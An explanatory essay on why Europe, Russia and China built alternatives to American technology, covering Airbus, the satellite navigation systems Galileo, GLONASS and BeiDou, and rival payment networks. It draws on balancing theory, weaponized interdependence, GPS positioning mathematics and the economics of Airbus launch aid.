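# Airbus, Galileo, BeiDou and separate payment networks: building alternatives to American technology

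## Why states duplicate technology they can already buy or use free

Since the 1970s, European governments, Russia and China have spent public money on airliners, satellite navigation systems and payment networks that do much the same work as ones the United States already supplied or dominated. A satellite navigation system sends timed radio signals from a group of satellites, which a receiver uses to work out its position and the time. The American system, the Global Positioning System (GPS), is free to use. Boeing would sell an airliner to almost any airline that could pay for it, and for years Visa and Mastercard cards worked in Moscow much as they did in Madrid. Some of the alternatives have grown into global businesses, while others are still little used outside the country that paid for them.

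In *GPS versus Galileo*, Scott Beidleman (2006), a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had worked with GPS, called it a puzzle that Europe would pay for its own system, Galileo, when it could already use GPS free. The United States also published the technical details that let companies anywhere design and sell GPS receivers, and most of Western Europe had been its ally since the Second World War.

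His own answer was that Europe wanted better performance, independence from the United States and a share of a growing market. He finished his research in early 2004, during tense negotiations between Washington and the European Union, and the European officials he approached did not reply. His account of European motives therefore rests mostly on official publications and the press, so it is good evidence of what Galileo's backers were saying in public but weaker evidence of their actual reasons.

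Duplication is harder to explain for payment networks because of the network effect, in which a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A new network has few users, so it has little to offer anyone considering joining. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2026) argues in *Network and Structural Power* that once a network has attracted enough users, the cost of creating an alternative rises and its appeal falls. China's payment system CIPS has 194 direct participants, while SWIFT, the network most of the world's banks use to exchange payment instructions, has more than 11,500 member institutions.

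The main projects, with the year in which each began to serve users, are these:

| Project | Sponsor | American-dominated system it duplicates | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus (airliners) | France and West Germany, later Spain and Britain | Boeing and other American airliners | 1974 |
| GLONASS (satellite navigation) | Soviet Union, then Russia | GPS | 1993 |
| BeiDou (satellite navigation) | China | GPS | 2000 in China, 2012 in Asia-Pacific, 2020 worldwide |
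| SPFS (payment messaging) | Russia's central bank | SWIFT | 2014 |
| Mir (card scheme) | Russia's central bank | Visa and Mastercard | 2015 |
| CIPS (payments in renminbi) | China's central bank | SWIFT and American dollar clearing | 2015 |
| Galileo (satellite navigation) | European Union | GPS | 2016 |
| C919 (airliner) | China | Boeing 737, and now the Airbus A320 | 2023 |
| MC-21 (airliner) | Russia | Boeing 737, and now the Airbus A320 | Not yet |

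A card scheme is the set of rules and the network that let a card from one bank work at another bank's merchants. Payment messaging is the exchange of payment instructions between banks, which is separate from settlement, the movement of the money itself. SWIFT, which handles messaging, is a Belgian cooperative that no American company owns, but Drezner counts American influence over it among Washington's tools of financial pressure.

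Airbus began as an alternative to American aircraft makers and is now one of the two suppliers that others want an alternative to. Russia's MC-21 airliner is one such attempt, though it has not yet carried paying passengers. The first production MC-21-310 had flown by early August 2026 but still needed certification (Ryan, 2026, *First Production Russian Yakovlev MC-21-310 Flies*). Aeroflot expects its first deliveries between September and December 2027 (Belkin, 2026, *MC-21 for Aeroflot*). Sergei Chemezov, who runs the Russian state corporation Rostec, says these aircraft will contain only Russian parts and systems, and presents the airliner as a competitor to Boeing and Airbus should they return to the Russian market (Balakirev, 2026, *Chemezov Reveals When MC-21 Deliveries to Aeroflot Will Begin*).

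Any list of these alternatives makes success look more common than it is, because it leaves out the projects that governments abandoned or never started. Drezner warns of this bias in the study of international networks and cites two that failed, the nineteenth-century Latin Monetary Union and the Soviet bloc's Council for Mutual Economic Assistance.

### The prediction that rivals would appear

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left a single great power, a condition that scholars of international relations call unipolarity. Some of them thought it could not last. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz expected other powers, alone or together, to balance American power. He named Japan, China and either Germany or a West European state as the likely new great powers, though he thought the United States would keep its economic and military lead for some years.

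No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. A weaker state may be comfortable with the strongest one today, but it cannot know who will govern that country in ten years or what they will want. So it has a reason to build up its own strength or look for allies. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called unipolarity the least durable of international arrangements, partly for this reason and partly because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. He pointed out that other states had combined against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He also admitted that the theory could predict that a balance would return but not when, which makes it hard to refute, since a balance that has not yet returned still might.

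Waltz's remarks about Europe bear on the technology projects, though he was writing about armies. He thought Europe had the population, money and technology of a great power but lacked the collective will to use them. The European Union could act in foreign and military policy only with its members' consent, which ruled out anything bold, but he considered its members' economic integration unprecedented. If he was right, Europeans had the best chance of responding together to American predominance through industry, since a shared aircraft company requires much less of their governments than a shared army.

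Christopher Layne, another American scholar, also predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise. In a footnote to *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne (2006) conceded, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He gave three reasons. He and others had overlooked that lesser powers would be tempted to side with the United States as well as to balance against it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had domestic problems that limited what they could do. And it is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

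The pull in both directions is the most useful of these for understanding Airbus or Galileo. A government that wants American protection and some insurance against American pressure can hardly leave the alliance, but it can pay for a second set of satellites. This is an inference from Layne's argument, which concerns military power, but it would explain why some of the most expensive duplicates came from America's allies.

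Layne abandoned his predicted timing but kept his theory, and suggested that China's rise might gradually be proving it right. Twenty years later, scholars still disagree about whether unipolarity has ended. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has called it "an anomaly", and Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, argue that it is over and that Washington has not adapted. They also cite the Indian analyst C. Raja Mohan, who thinks talk of a multipolar world is premature. On networks specifically, Drezner finds that the United States still holds more power than anyone else, while China builds substitutes and American allies consider relying less on the United States.

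### What counts as balancing

Part of this disagreement is about what "counterbalancing" means. A state counterbalances when it acts to offset the power of a much stronger state and would not do so if that state were weaker. The second condition excludes the many things states do that inconvenience the United States for reasons unrelated to American strength.

Hard balancing means countering another state's power by building up one's own military or forming alliances. A military build-up is called internal balancing because the state draws on its own resources, while forming an alliance is called external balancing. Britain did both against Germany before 1914, building battleships and setting aside its quarrels with France and Russia to side with them.

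Soft balancing uses non-military means such as diplomacy and international institutions. The standard example is the opposition of France, Germany and Russia to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, though Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, found no sign that fear of American power explained that opposition.

Layne added a further kind, leash-slipping. A state that slips the leash wants to be able to act without the dominant state's permission and to have its wishes carry some weight, though it does not expect that state to attack it. One of his cases is Britain's atomic bomb. Clement Attlee, the prime minister who decided to build it, later explained the decision by citing the Americans, not the Soviet Union: "We couldn't allow ourselves to be wholly in their hands."

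In economic prebalancing, a state first closes the economic and technological gap with the dominant state and leaves any arms build-up for later, to avoid provoking the stronger side too soon. Layne's example is China. He took its talk of a "peaceful rise" as evidence that its leaders feared the United States would act before China was strong enough to resist.

Technology projects fit these last two kinds better than the others, since airliners do not deter attacks and card schemes are not diplomatic protests. A separate system can let a government make more decisions without worrying about its supplier. Beidleman records that the European Commission's energy and transport department argued that the Union would be "impotent" without its own satellite navigation if it ever wanted to undertake a security mission that Washington did not favour. This argument for Galileo closely matches the definition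 of leash-slipping. A Russian card scheme offers a civilian version of the same freedom, because shops can go on taking cards after a quarrel with the West. China's C919 looks more like economic prebalancing, an attempt to catch up in an industry where the country has long depended on foreign suppliers.

These terms don't fit every case well. Layne's three cases of leash-slipping are all military (the other two are de Gaulle's France in the 1960s and the European Union's defence policy), so applying the term to bank cards takes it further than he did. Prebalancing implies that an arms build-up may follow, which is plausible for China but very unlikely for Airbus. GLONASS began as a Soviet military system during the Cold War, so the older term "internal balancing" describes it well enough.

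Airbus and GLONASS both started well before 1991, so the collapse of the Soviet Union cannot have prompted them. This is evidence against reading every project in the table as a response to unipolarity, but weaker evidence against leash-slipping, because two of Layne's cases also come from the Cold War, when Western Europe already depended heavily on the United States.

He also distinguishes balancing, which a state attempts, from a balance of power, which is an outcome. A project may be a sincere attempt to offset American power and still achieve very little.

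### Four motives for building a duplicate

Governments tend to put security against being cut off first among their motives. The European Parliament warned that losing European control over navigation would put the continent's sovereignty and safety "in serious danger". Beidleman, who quotes the warning, thought the risk of losing GPS in a crisis was remote. But a supplier can also provide a service on conditions that protect its own business. When France and Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, they needed the United States to launch it. Washington refused until it had assurances that Symphonie would not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that the Americans had set up. The Europeans accepted the condition, got their launch, and went on to develop their own rocket, Ariane.

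Symphonie also shows how closely security and industrial profit are linked. Its builders wanted a place in a commercial market as well as freedom from someone else's rules. European officials hoped Galileo would win Europe a large share of the sales of receivers and services, and perhaps set the world's technical standard. Beidleman reports that Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, thought the most important reason to build Galileo was to maintain Europe's high-technology industry. According to the Prague Security Studies Institute (PSSI), BeiDou fits the Chinese government's plans to lead in new industries by writing their rules.

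Prestige is harder to measure, though its advocates sometimes appeal to it openly. An adviser on the European side said of Galileo that Europe "wanted to show that they could indeed do something". The French president Jacques Chirac warned that without it Europeans would become "vassals" of the United States. Beidleman classifies that remark as being about prestige, but it could equally be about security, and Chirac may not have separated the two.

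States also duplicate technology for domestic political reasons, such as creating jobs and satisfying regions, ministries and the firms that expect the contracts. Brooks and Wohlforth list domestic political incentives among the explanations that scholars of balancing tend to neglect. Outsiders can mistake policies with domestic aims for foreign strategy. Drezner thinks China's grip on the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, was more likely an unintended result of policies meant to create jobs in China, though many outsiders see it as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. Governments seldom advertise domestic political motives, so official documents will tend to understate them.

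One project can serve all four purposes, and its sponsors don't have to agree on which matters most. Beidleman found that Britain wanted every public statement about Galileo to stress its civilian uses. But France threatened to withdraw its support unless the satellites also carried an encrypted signal that armed forces could use.

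## How the owner of a system can degrade it or cut users off

A government has more reason to pay for its own system if the owner of the existing one can seriously harm its users, and how much harm the owner can do depends on the technology. The United States can make GPS less accurate for the whole world but would struggle to deny it to one person. A bank can close one customer's account in an afternoon without affecting the others. An airline that loses its supplier can usually keep flying for months, though with fewer and fewer aircraft.

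### How a receiver finds its position

A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a signal that includes the time it was sent. The receiver subtracts that time from the arrival time on its own clock to get the travel time, then multiplies the result by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The European Space Agency's explainer *Galileo* (2023) gives the travel time from a Galileo satellite, 23,222 kilometres up, as about a twelfth of a second.

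Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a clock that is wrong by one nanosecond makes the measured distance wrong by about 30 centimetres. An error of a thousand nanoseconds makes it wrong by about 300 metres. Atomic clocks are accurate enough for this, but phones don't contain them, and the cheap clock in an ordinary receiver is far too inaccurate.

The way round this is to treat the receiver's clock error as one more thing to calculate. Say that the first satellite is at the point (x₁, y₁, z₁), which the receiver can work out from the broadcast. The receiver itself is at an unknown point (x, y, z), and its clock is fast by an unknown amount b. The distance it measures is

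p₁ = √((x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)² + (z − z₁)²) + cb

where c is the speed of light. The square root is the true distance, and cb is the extra distance that the fast clock adds. Engineers call p₁ a pseudorange because of that extra. With four unknowns (x, y, z and b) the receiver needs four equations, and each satellite supplies one. Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, part of a university course, gives this as the reason a receiver needs at least four satellites.

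The receiver's clock error affects all four distance measurements equally. If the clock is a microsecond fast, every distance comes out 300 metres too long, and spheres with those radii drawn around the four satellites will not meet at one point. Subtracting 300 metres from each radius makes them meet. This correction also gives the receiver the correct time, which is why operators of power grids and phone networks use GPS as a clock.

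The full equation in Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation* also includes errors in the satellite's clock and reported orbit, atmospheric delays, reflections off nearby objects and receiver noise. The system's operator supplies the clock and orbit figures. Satellite clocks drift, so ground stations measure the drift and send up corrections, which Galileo's satellites rebroadcast at least every 100 minutes. A basic receiver has to use the figures it receives. If the operator deliberately puts an error into the timing or orbit figures, every receiver that relies on them will calculate the wrong position.

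### Selective Availability

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites added a changing error to the signal, mainly by varying its timing, and military receivers had the keys to remove it. Small timing errors were enough, since an error of a third of a microsecond makes the measured distance wrong by 100 metres.

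*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a US government summary, predicted that switching the error off would improve civilian accuracy from within 100 metres to within 20. Until then, a basic car navigation system could be wrong by a block or two. The gain was bigger at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, where, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, 95 per cent of recorded positions fell within a radius of 45.0 metres on 1 May and 6.3 metres on 3 May. The Erlanger receiver used two frequencies to cancel the signal delay caused by the upper atmosphere, which cheap receivers could not do, so the official forecast is probably closer to what a driver or hiker got.

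The improvement took a minute or two and came at the same time in Kentucky, Kenya, Antarctica, Krasnoyarsk in Russia and Wuhan in China. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), another official page, explains that the United States could not apply the policy to only one region. Selective Availability therefore cannot explain the Chinese story that Washington cut off one cargo ship's GPS in 1993, though local jamming could.

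Americans also had to put up with the error their government added to the signal. To reduce it, the US Coast Guard ran stations at precisely known positions that measured the error and broadcast corrections, bringing accuracy to between one and three metres. Thirty-four countries had installed similar stations by 2000. A foreign government could undo much of the degradation this way, but corrections would be useless if the signal stopped altogether.

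In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said threat assessments had found that ending the degradation posed minimal risk to national security. He added that the United States had shown it could instead deny GPS signals region by region.

The US government said it had no intention of using Selective Availability again, but it kept the ability to do so. *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003), a study for the European Union's security institute, noted that the American president had the final say on using it. A president's promise not to use it did not bind later presidents. The government did not announce until September 2007 that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to the official page *Selective Availability*. By then Europe had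 been developing Galileo for five years.

### Jamming and secret codes

An army can deny GPS in one region by jamming it, which means transmitting radio noise that drowns out the faint signal from space. It can also "spoof" receivers with fake signals that make them calculate a false position. Neither method requires owning satellites, so Russia or anyone else with suitable transmitters can jam GPS. The owner's advantage is that it can keep an encrypted signal for its own forces.

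Encryption can restrict a GPS signal to chosen users because a receiver must know the signal's pattern to measure when it arrives. Each satellite broadcasts patterns of ones and zeros. The basic civilian pattern has 1,023 digits and repeats every millisecond. *Stand-Alone Positioning*, a textbook chapter on Stanford University's site, describes how the receiver generates its own copy of the pattern and shifts it until the two line up, which shows when the signal arrived. The United States publishes the civilian patterns but keeps the military ones secret, so a receiver without the key can't generate the copy it needs to time the military signals.

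The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes a two-tier system in which only users authorised to decrypt its restricted signals get what the Pentagon calls the Precise Positioning Service. Civilian ground receivers can still track the encrypted signals imperfectly without a key, and *Stand-Alone Positioning* notes that their operators do so to improve accuracy.

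An army with an encrypted signal of its own can try to jam the civilian one over a battlefield and still navigate. This tactic, which Lindström and Gasparini call "asymmetric use", works less well if the enemy can switch to another country's satellites. Beidleman warned that Galileo, as Europe first proposed it, would greatly complicate American efforts to deny navigation to hostile users. An independent system can therefore weaken the GPS owner's power over anyone able to use the alternative, including people who did not help build it.

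An owner can also exclude particular users from encrypted services. Galileo has one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments, armed forces and emergency services. Britain helped build Galileo. The Space Review's *Global navigation satellite systems* recounts that the European Union reserved key features for its members, and that Britain's part in the project ended when it left the Union. People in Britain can still use Galileo's open signal, which anyone can receive.

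### Licences, spare parts and safety certificates

The US government can restrict aircraft sales through export licences, which it requires for many engines and much of the avionics, the electronics that pilots use to navigate and control an aircraft. Its rules continue to apply after the parts leave the country. They also cover many foreign-made products if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually a quarter, or a tenth for the most heavily sanctioned countries. Airbus therefore needed US licences to sell aircraft to Iran, and in 2018 the US government announced that it would revoke them.

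Aircraft engines are particularly hard to replace because designers fit the wing, mountings and control software to one or two engine models, and switching to another takes years of redesign and testing. Refusing export licences for engines, as the US government briefly did for China's C919 in 2025, can therefore stop production of new aircraft, though it does not ground those already in service.

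Those aircraft need spare parts. Airlines have to replace some rotating parts in a jet engine after a fixed number of flights. An airline without a supplier can use up its stock, strip parts from other aircraft or buy through a third country. This keeps aircraft flying for longer, but it costs more, and the number fit to fly gradually falls.

A manufacturer can also put pressure on airlines by withholding updates, which it can do without access to the aircraft. Navigation databases, which contain routes, beacons and runway data, normally come in a new edition every 28 days. Airlines also need updated maintenance manuals and corrections to the software that runs the engines and flight controls.

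Safety certification affects where an airliner can be sold and flown. The regulator in the manufacturer's country approves the design, and foreign regulators then decide whether to accept that approval. The American and European agencies matter most, because many other countries, leasing companies and insurers rely on their judgement. A Chinese airliner without their certificates can fly inside China but has little chance in most large foreign markets. Regulators have good safety reasons to take their time over a new aircraft from an inexperienced manufacturer, so it can be very hard to tell whether a delay is caution or obstruction.

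### The layers of a payment

A payment has several layers, run by different organisations. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Vietnamese factory a million dollars. The importer's bank sends an instruction to pay, usually over SWIFT. This step is called payment messaging, and no money has moved yet.

Most foreign banks have no account of their own at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. So the Turkish and Vietnamese banks each keep dollars with a correspondent bank, typically in New York. Clearing means matching the payment with others and calculating what the two correspondent banks owe each other. Settlement means moving the money, for instance between their accounts at the Federal Reserve. The payment therefore passes through banks that must obey American sanctions law, even though the goods never enter the United States.

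Card payments go through similar steps. The shop's bank asks the customer's bank for approval through the card scheme. The scheme later calculates what each bank owes, and the banks then settle.

| Layer | What it does | Main example | American control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card scheme | Connects the shop's bank with the customer's | Visa, Mastercard | Direct, since both are American companies |
| Payment messaging | Carries instructions between banks | SWIFT | Mostly indirect, through the threat of sanctions |
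| Clearing | Calculates what banks owe each other | CHIPS in New York (not China's CIPS) | Direct for dollars, indirect for other currencies |
| Settlement | Moves the money | Accounts at the Federal Reserve | Direct for dollars, indirect for other currencies |

The United States has indirect control over payments in other currencies because the dollar is useful to banks. If a French bank pays an Iranian company in euros, the payment doesn't have to pass through New York. But Washington can threaten to cut the bank off from dollars, and few international banks would give up their dollar business to keep an Iranian customer. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) notes that many of the penalties the United States reimposed over Iran in 2018 applied to foreign firms, including firms that might have no presence in the United States.

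European jurisdiction over SWIFT gave Iranian banks less protection from American pressure than might have been expected. In 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States needed European agreement to use SWIFT against Iran then, and might have struggled to act alone. But in 2018 SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, although the European Union opposed the move. SWIFT said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

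### Farrell and Newman's theory

Farrell and Newman use "weaponized interdependence" to mean a state's use of shared economic networks to coerce others. They argue that networks tend to concentrate, partly because of the network effect, until a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Companies usually build these hubs to make or save money, without foreign policy in mind.

SWIFT itself began partly as an alternative to an American system. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own way of sending payment messages. European banks and its American rivals worried about becoming dependent on this system, so a group of them built SWIFT. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, when SWIFT carried its first message, roughly 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By the turn of the century nearly all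 major international banks did, and leaving had become very difficult.

A state with power over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read the information passing through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which a few guards could watch everyone. In 1992 SWIFT refused a request for its records from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, where it was subject to American law, and secretly handed over information for years. European politicians later protested about privacy, but their governments largely accepted the programme in return for a share of the intelligence.

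Both effects are possible only if most traffic passes through a few hubs and the state has legal or physical power over them. The oil market has too many suppliers to offer a single point of control. The state also needs institutions at home that can use its position, such as the Treasury office that enforces American sanctions. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent office, and it could act only when its members agreed.

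The internet shows why those institutions matter. Much of its traffic passes through American companies and cables, and American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from it. But in the cases Farrell and Newman studied, the US government did not make internet companies cut off other states. It had few legal tools to do so, and it thought an open internet served American interests.

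Their theory fits payments best. A bank knows who its customers are, so it can refuse one of them and keep records on all the others. The theory fits open satellite navigation less well. One government controls the whole system, which should make it an ideal chokepoint, but the signal goes out to everyone. Ordinary receivers send nothing back, so the owner cannot tell who is using it. BeiDou is a partial exception because it also offers two-way messaging, and The Space Review reports an American official's concern that China could use this to locate receivers.

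A navigation receiver can also use several systems at once. The first person with a Galileo receiver could keep using GPS and benefit from Galileo's satellites without persuading anyone else to switch. A new payment network, by contrast, is of little use to its first members until many others join.

Aircraft fit the theory less neatly. An airline that relies on Boeing depends on a single supplier, and Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, notes that this kind of two-party dependence is easier to escape than dependence on a network. The airline can in principle buy elsewhere, but the main alternative is Airbus, whose aircraft also contain American parts, so switching does not remove the need for American permission. Certification looks more like a hub, since approval from two agencies gives access to so many markets.

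Farrell and Newman use their two case histories to check whether the theory is plausible. The cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it makes a government change its policy. Drezner is sceptical that it often does. He thinks the first Trump administration achieved very little through economic coercion, and he warns against calling every form of economic pressure "weaponized".

Using a hub as a weapon also gives other countries a reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman think the greater threat to American power would come from West European allies, who already control some hubs and could credibly build others. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States is now a target of the same tactic, and dates the change to the country's "framework deal" with China in June 2025.

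Drezner suggests that networks spread partly because nobody has abused them yet, and that states are less wary of networks run by companies than of those run by governments. This may help explain the order in which the alternatives appeared. Europe began developing Galileo without waiting to be cut off from GPS, which the American military had owned from the start. Russia launched its own alternative to SWIFT, which belonged to banks, only in 2014, when Western governments were threatening to disconnect the country.

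## How government loans carried Airbus into a market led by Boeing

In 1970 Boeing had about 60 per cent of the world market for large airliners and Douglas another 26 per cent, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study by American Compass, an American group that favours industrial policy. European firms had been building jets since the 1950s without threatening that lead. Baldwin and Krugman's *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988) lists deliveries up to 1984 of 279 French Caravelles, 117 British Tridents and 14 Concordes, compared with 1,834 Boeing 727s.

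French and German manufacturers formed Airbus in December 1970 with money from their governments. When ministers from France, West Germany and Britain agreed on the project in 1967, they said they wanted to strengthen European cooperation in aviation technology and promote economic and technological progress. They were thinking more about industry than about security, since nobody was threatening to stop selling airliners to Europe. Airbus has done very well as an industrial project, because it now delivers more airliners than Boeing. It is much harder to say whether taxpayers got a good deal.

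### Why the first aircraft cost so much

Before a manufacturer can deliver an airliner, it has to design, test and certify it, and equip a factory to make it. Baldwin and Krugman put this initial cost at $1.5 billion for a medium-range wide-body (an aircraft with two aisles) such as the Airbus A300 or the Boeing 767. To recover that money, a company needs $15 million from each aircraft if it sells 100, but only $3 million if it sells 500. In 1984 such an aircraft sold for about $50 million, so the difference could easily decide whether the company made a profit.

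Building each aircraft also gets cheaper with practice. Workers get faster at jobs they have done before, and engineers correct the parts that don't fit. The usual formula for this learning curve is

cₙ = c₁ × n^(−g)

where c₁ is the cost of building the first aircraft, cₙ is the cost of the nth, and g measures how fast costs fall. If each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent, then 2^(−g) = 0.8 and g is about 0.32. The second aircraft costs 80 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 64 per cent and the eighth 51 per cent. The hundredth costs about 23 per cent.

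Small differences in the rate of learning, the percentage by which unit costs fall each time cumulative output doubles, matter a lot. The US Commerce Department and Douglas estimated that this rate for a hypothetical 150-seat airliner would be about 29 per cent for the first ten aircraft and 19 per cent after the fiftieth. Baldwin and Krugman used a slower rate in their model, about 13 per cent, which leaves the hundredth aircraft costing 40 per cent as much as the first. If the first aircraft costs four times its selling price to build, a manufacturer with a 20 per cent rate stops losing money on each new aircraft at about the 75th, while one with a 13 per cent rate has to build about a thousand.

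A newcomer therefore sells its first aircraft at a loss, competing with a company that has already built hundreds. It gets an opening when the established company launches a new model, because much of the learning has to start again. These openings are rare, since a successful design stays in production for about twenty years. A company that misjudges an opening may not survive.

American companies had this problem too. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each brought out a three-engined wide-body in the early 1970s, the DC-10 and the L-1011. The planes were so similar that they competed for the same customers, and there weren't enough customers for both. By the end of 1984 the companies had delivered 627 between them, and both had lost a lot of money. Lockheed stopped making airliners.

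### A game with room for one winner

The economist Paul Krugman used Boeing and Airbus to show how a fairly small subsidy might change who wins such a market. In the example in Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, each company has to decide whether to build a 150-seat aircraft. The numbers are profits beyond the normal return on the money invested:

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
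| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Either company would like to have the market to itself, but if both build, both lose money. Krugman gives Boeing a head start, so it can commit first. Boeing builds, Airbus stays out because it would lose 5 by entering, and Boeing makes 100.

Now suppose that before Boeing commits itself, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would make 5 if both build, 110 if it builds alone and nothing if it stays out, so it will build. Boeing would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out. Airbus ends up with 110, of which 10 came from taxpayers, so Europe as a whole is 100 better off.

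The result depends on Boeing believing the promise and giving up. If Boeing builds anyway, Airbus loses 5 before the subsidy of 10, which turns the loss into a profit of 5. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a set of textbook notes, judges a subsidy in this kind of game by whether it generates more extra profit than it costs. In this case, the subsidy would cost 10 and raise Airbus's profit by only 5.

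Krugman didn't think the example justified much intervention. A real government doesn't know the numbers in the table or how the other company will react. Economists had already shown that the best policy could change from subsidising exports to taxing them if companies competed by setting prices instead of quantities. If the market has room for four or five manufacturers, competition will remove most of the extra profit, and the subsidy will benefit foreign customers through lower prices. An aircraft programme also takes engineers and money from other industries, which might have used them better.

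He also worried that the losing country might retaliate, and that companies would lobby for subsidies whether or not the subsidies would benefit the public. He concluded that free trade was still a good rule of thumb, though economists could no longer claim it was always the best policy.

For simplicity, the game also assumes that nobody in Europe or America buys the aircraft. That leaves out the airlines and passengers who gain from lower prices when two companies compete. In the first real contest, Boeing competed rather than staying out, and began delivering the 767 in 1982 as a direct rival to the A300. Baldwin and Krugman thought the outcome might be different for the smaller A320, which Airbus was then developing.

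### How launch aid works

European governments supported Airbus mainly through launch aid, a loan for developing an aircraft, which the manufacturer repays from sales of that aircraft. Suppose a government lends €900 million and the manufacturer agrees to repay €3 million for each aircraft it delivers. The government recovers its €900 million once the manufacturer has delivered 300. If the manufacturer delivers only 100, the government gets back €300 million and loses the rest, whereas a bank would still have demanded the full amount.

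Even 300 sales would give the government a poor return, because the repayments come so late. If deliveries begin in the sixth year and run at 30 a year for ten years, the repayments are worth only about €545 million in today's money at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The government would need about 500 sales in those ten years to match an ordinary 5 per cent loan. Real contracts usually include some interest, and may include royalties that continue after the loan is repaid, so a government can profit from a bestseller.

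Baldwin and Krugman thought Airbus's government loans worked much more like shares than debt, since Airbus repaid them only to the extent that it made money. With these loans, known as launch aid, Airbus could start developing an aircraft that a bank would have refused to finance. European governments denied that the loans were a subsidy, because they expected full repayment. Boeing said no company would have developed the A300 on normal commercial terms. According to Baldwin and Krugman, most observers agreed with Boeing about that, but not necessarily with its very large estimates of the subsidy.

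Unlike launch aid, some of the government help was not a loan and had nothing to do with developing aircraft. Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, while Airbus paid most of its workers in European currencies, so a weak dollar could wipe out its profit on a sale. The German government promised to compensate the German partner if the dollar fell below 1.80 marks. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute of World Economics, expected this guarantee to cost the government about 240 million marks in 1990.

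The Europeans replied that Boeing also got public money, through American military contracts. These contracts can help pay for engineers and research that a company also uses for its airliners. But the size of that benefit is hard to measure, which is one reason the two sides argued about it for decades.

### From the A300 to the A320

Britain had helped plan the A300, but its government withdrew in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell. The British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a supplier and built the wings. Spain joined in 1971, and Britain returned as a full partner in 1979.

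The partners divided the work by country. French factories made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, German ones made much of the fuselage, British ones the wings and Spanish ones the horizontal tail. Airbus flew the large sections to Toulouse in Super Guppies, bulbous cargo planes that an American company had converted from old Boeing airliners. This may have cost more than using one big factory, but it let each government point to jobs at home when it asked its parliament for money.

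The arrangement also gave each partner something the others needed. *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (Nouveau, 2026), which compares Airbus with other joint European projects, lists this as one of four factors that strongly influence whether such cooperation succeeds. The other three are that governments and companies believe they are getting a fair share of the benefits, that the partners have no attractive alternative, and that governments can influence demand. Airbus had some help with demand at first, because the governments of its main partners also owned airlines. Air France was the first airline to fly the A300, in 1974.

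The engines were American, although the original plan was for a larger aircraft with new engines from Rolls-Royce. Rolls-Royce was putting most of its effort into an engine for Lockheed, so Airbus made the aircraft smaller to use engines already under development for American wide-bodies, and chose General Electric's CF6 for the first version. This avoided the cost and risk of developing an engine and an aircraft together, and gave a large American company a reason to want Airbus to succeed.

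Airbus designed the A300 to fill a gap in the market. It was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run than the older single-aisle jets, and at first it had no close competitor. But it sold very slowly, with four delivered in 1974 and only 57 in the first five years. Aircraft become cheaper to build as a manufacturer gains experience, so slow sales kept Airbus's production costs high for longer. A private company would have had trouble persuading its investors to wait.

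Airbus needed American customers because the United States was by far the largest market for airliners. In 1977 Eastern Air Lines agreed to try four A300s for six months without paying to lease them, and the next year it ordered 23. Airbus and General Electric helped finance the purchase. The American government did not use tariffs to keep the aircraft out. In 1979 the United States and the European Community signed an agreement that abolished tariffs on civil aircraft and parts, which also helped Boeing's exports.

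Deliveries of the A300 rose to 40 in 1980 and 46 in 1982, then fell to 21 in 1983 after Boeing's 767 arrived. Airbus had shown it could build an airliner that people wanted, but it was still losing money.

Airbus's breakthrough was the A320, a single-aisle aircraft for the much larger market in which Boeing sold the 737. Airbus launched it in 1984, and airlines began flying it in 1988. The pilot's controls sent electronic signals to computers instead of pulling on cables, and the computers could prevent some dangerous maneuvers. Airbus used similar cockpits and controls in its later aircraft, so pilots could move between them with less retraining. This made other Airbus models more attractive to airlines that already had one.

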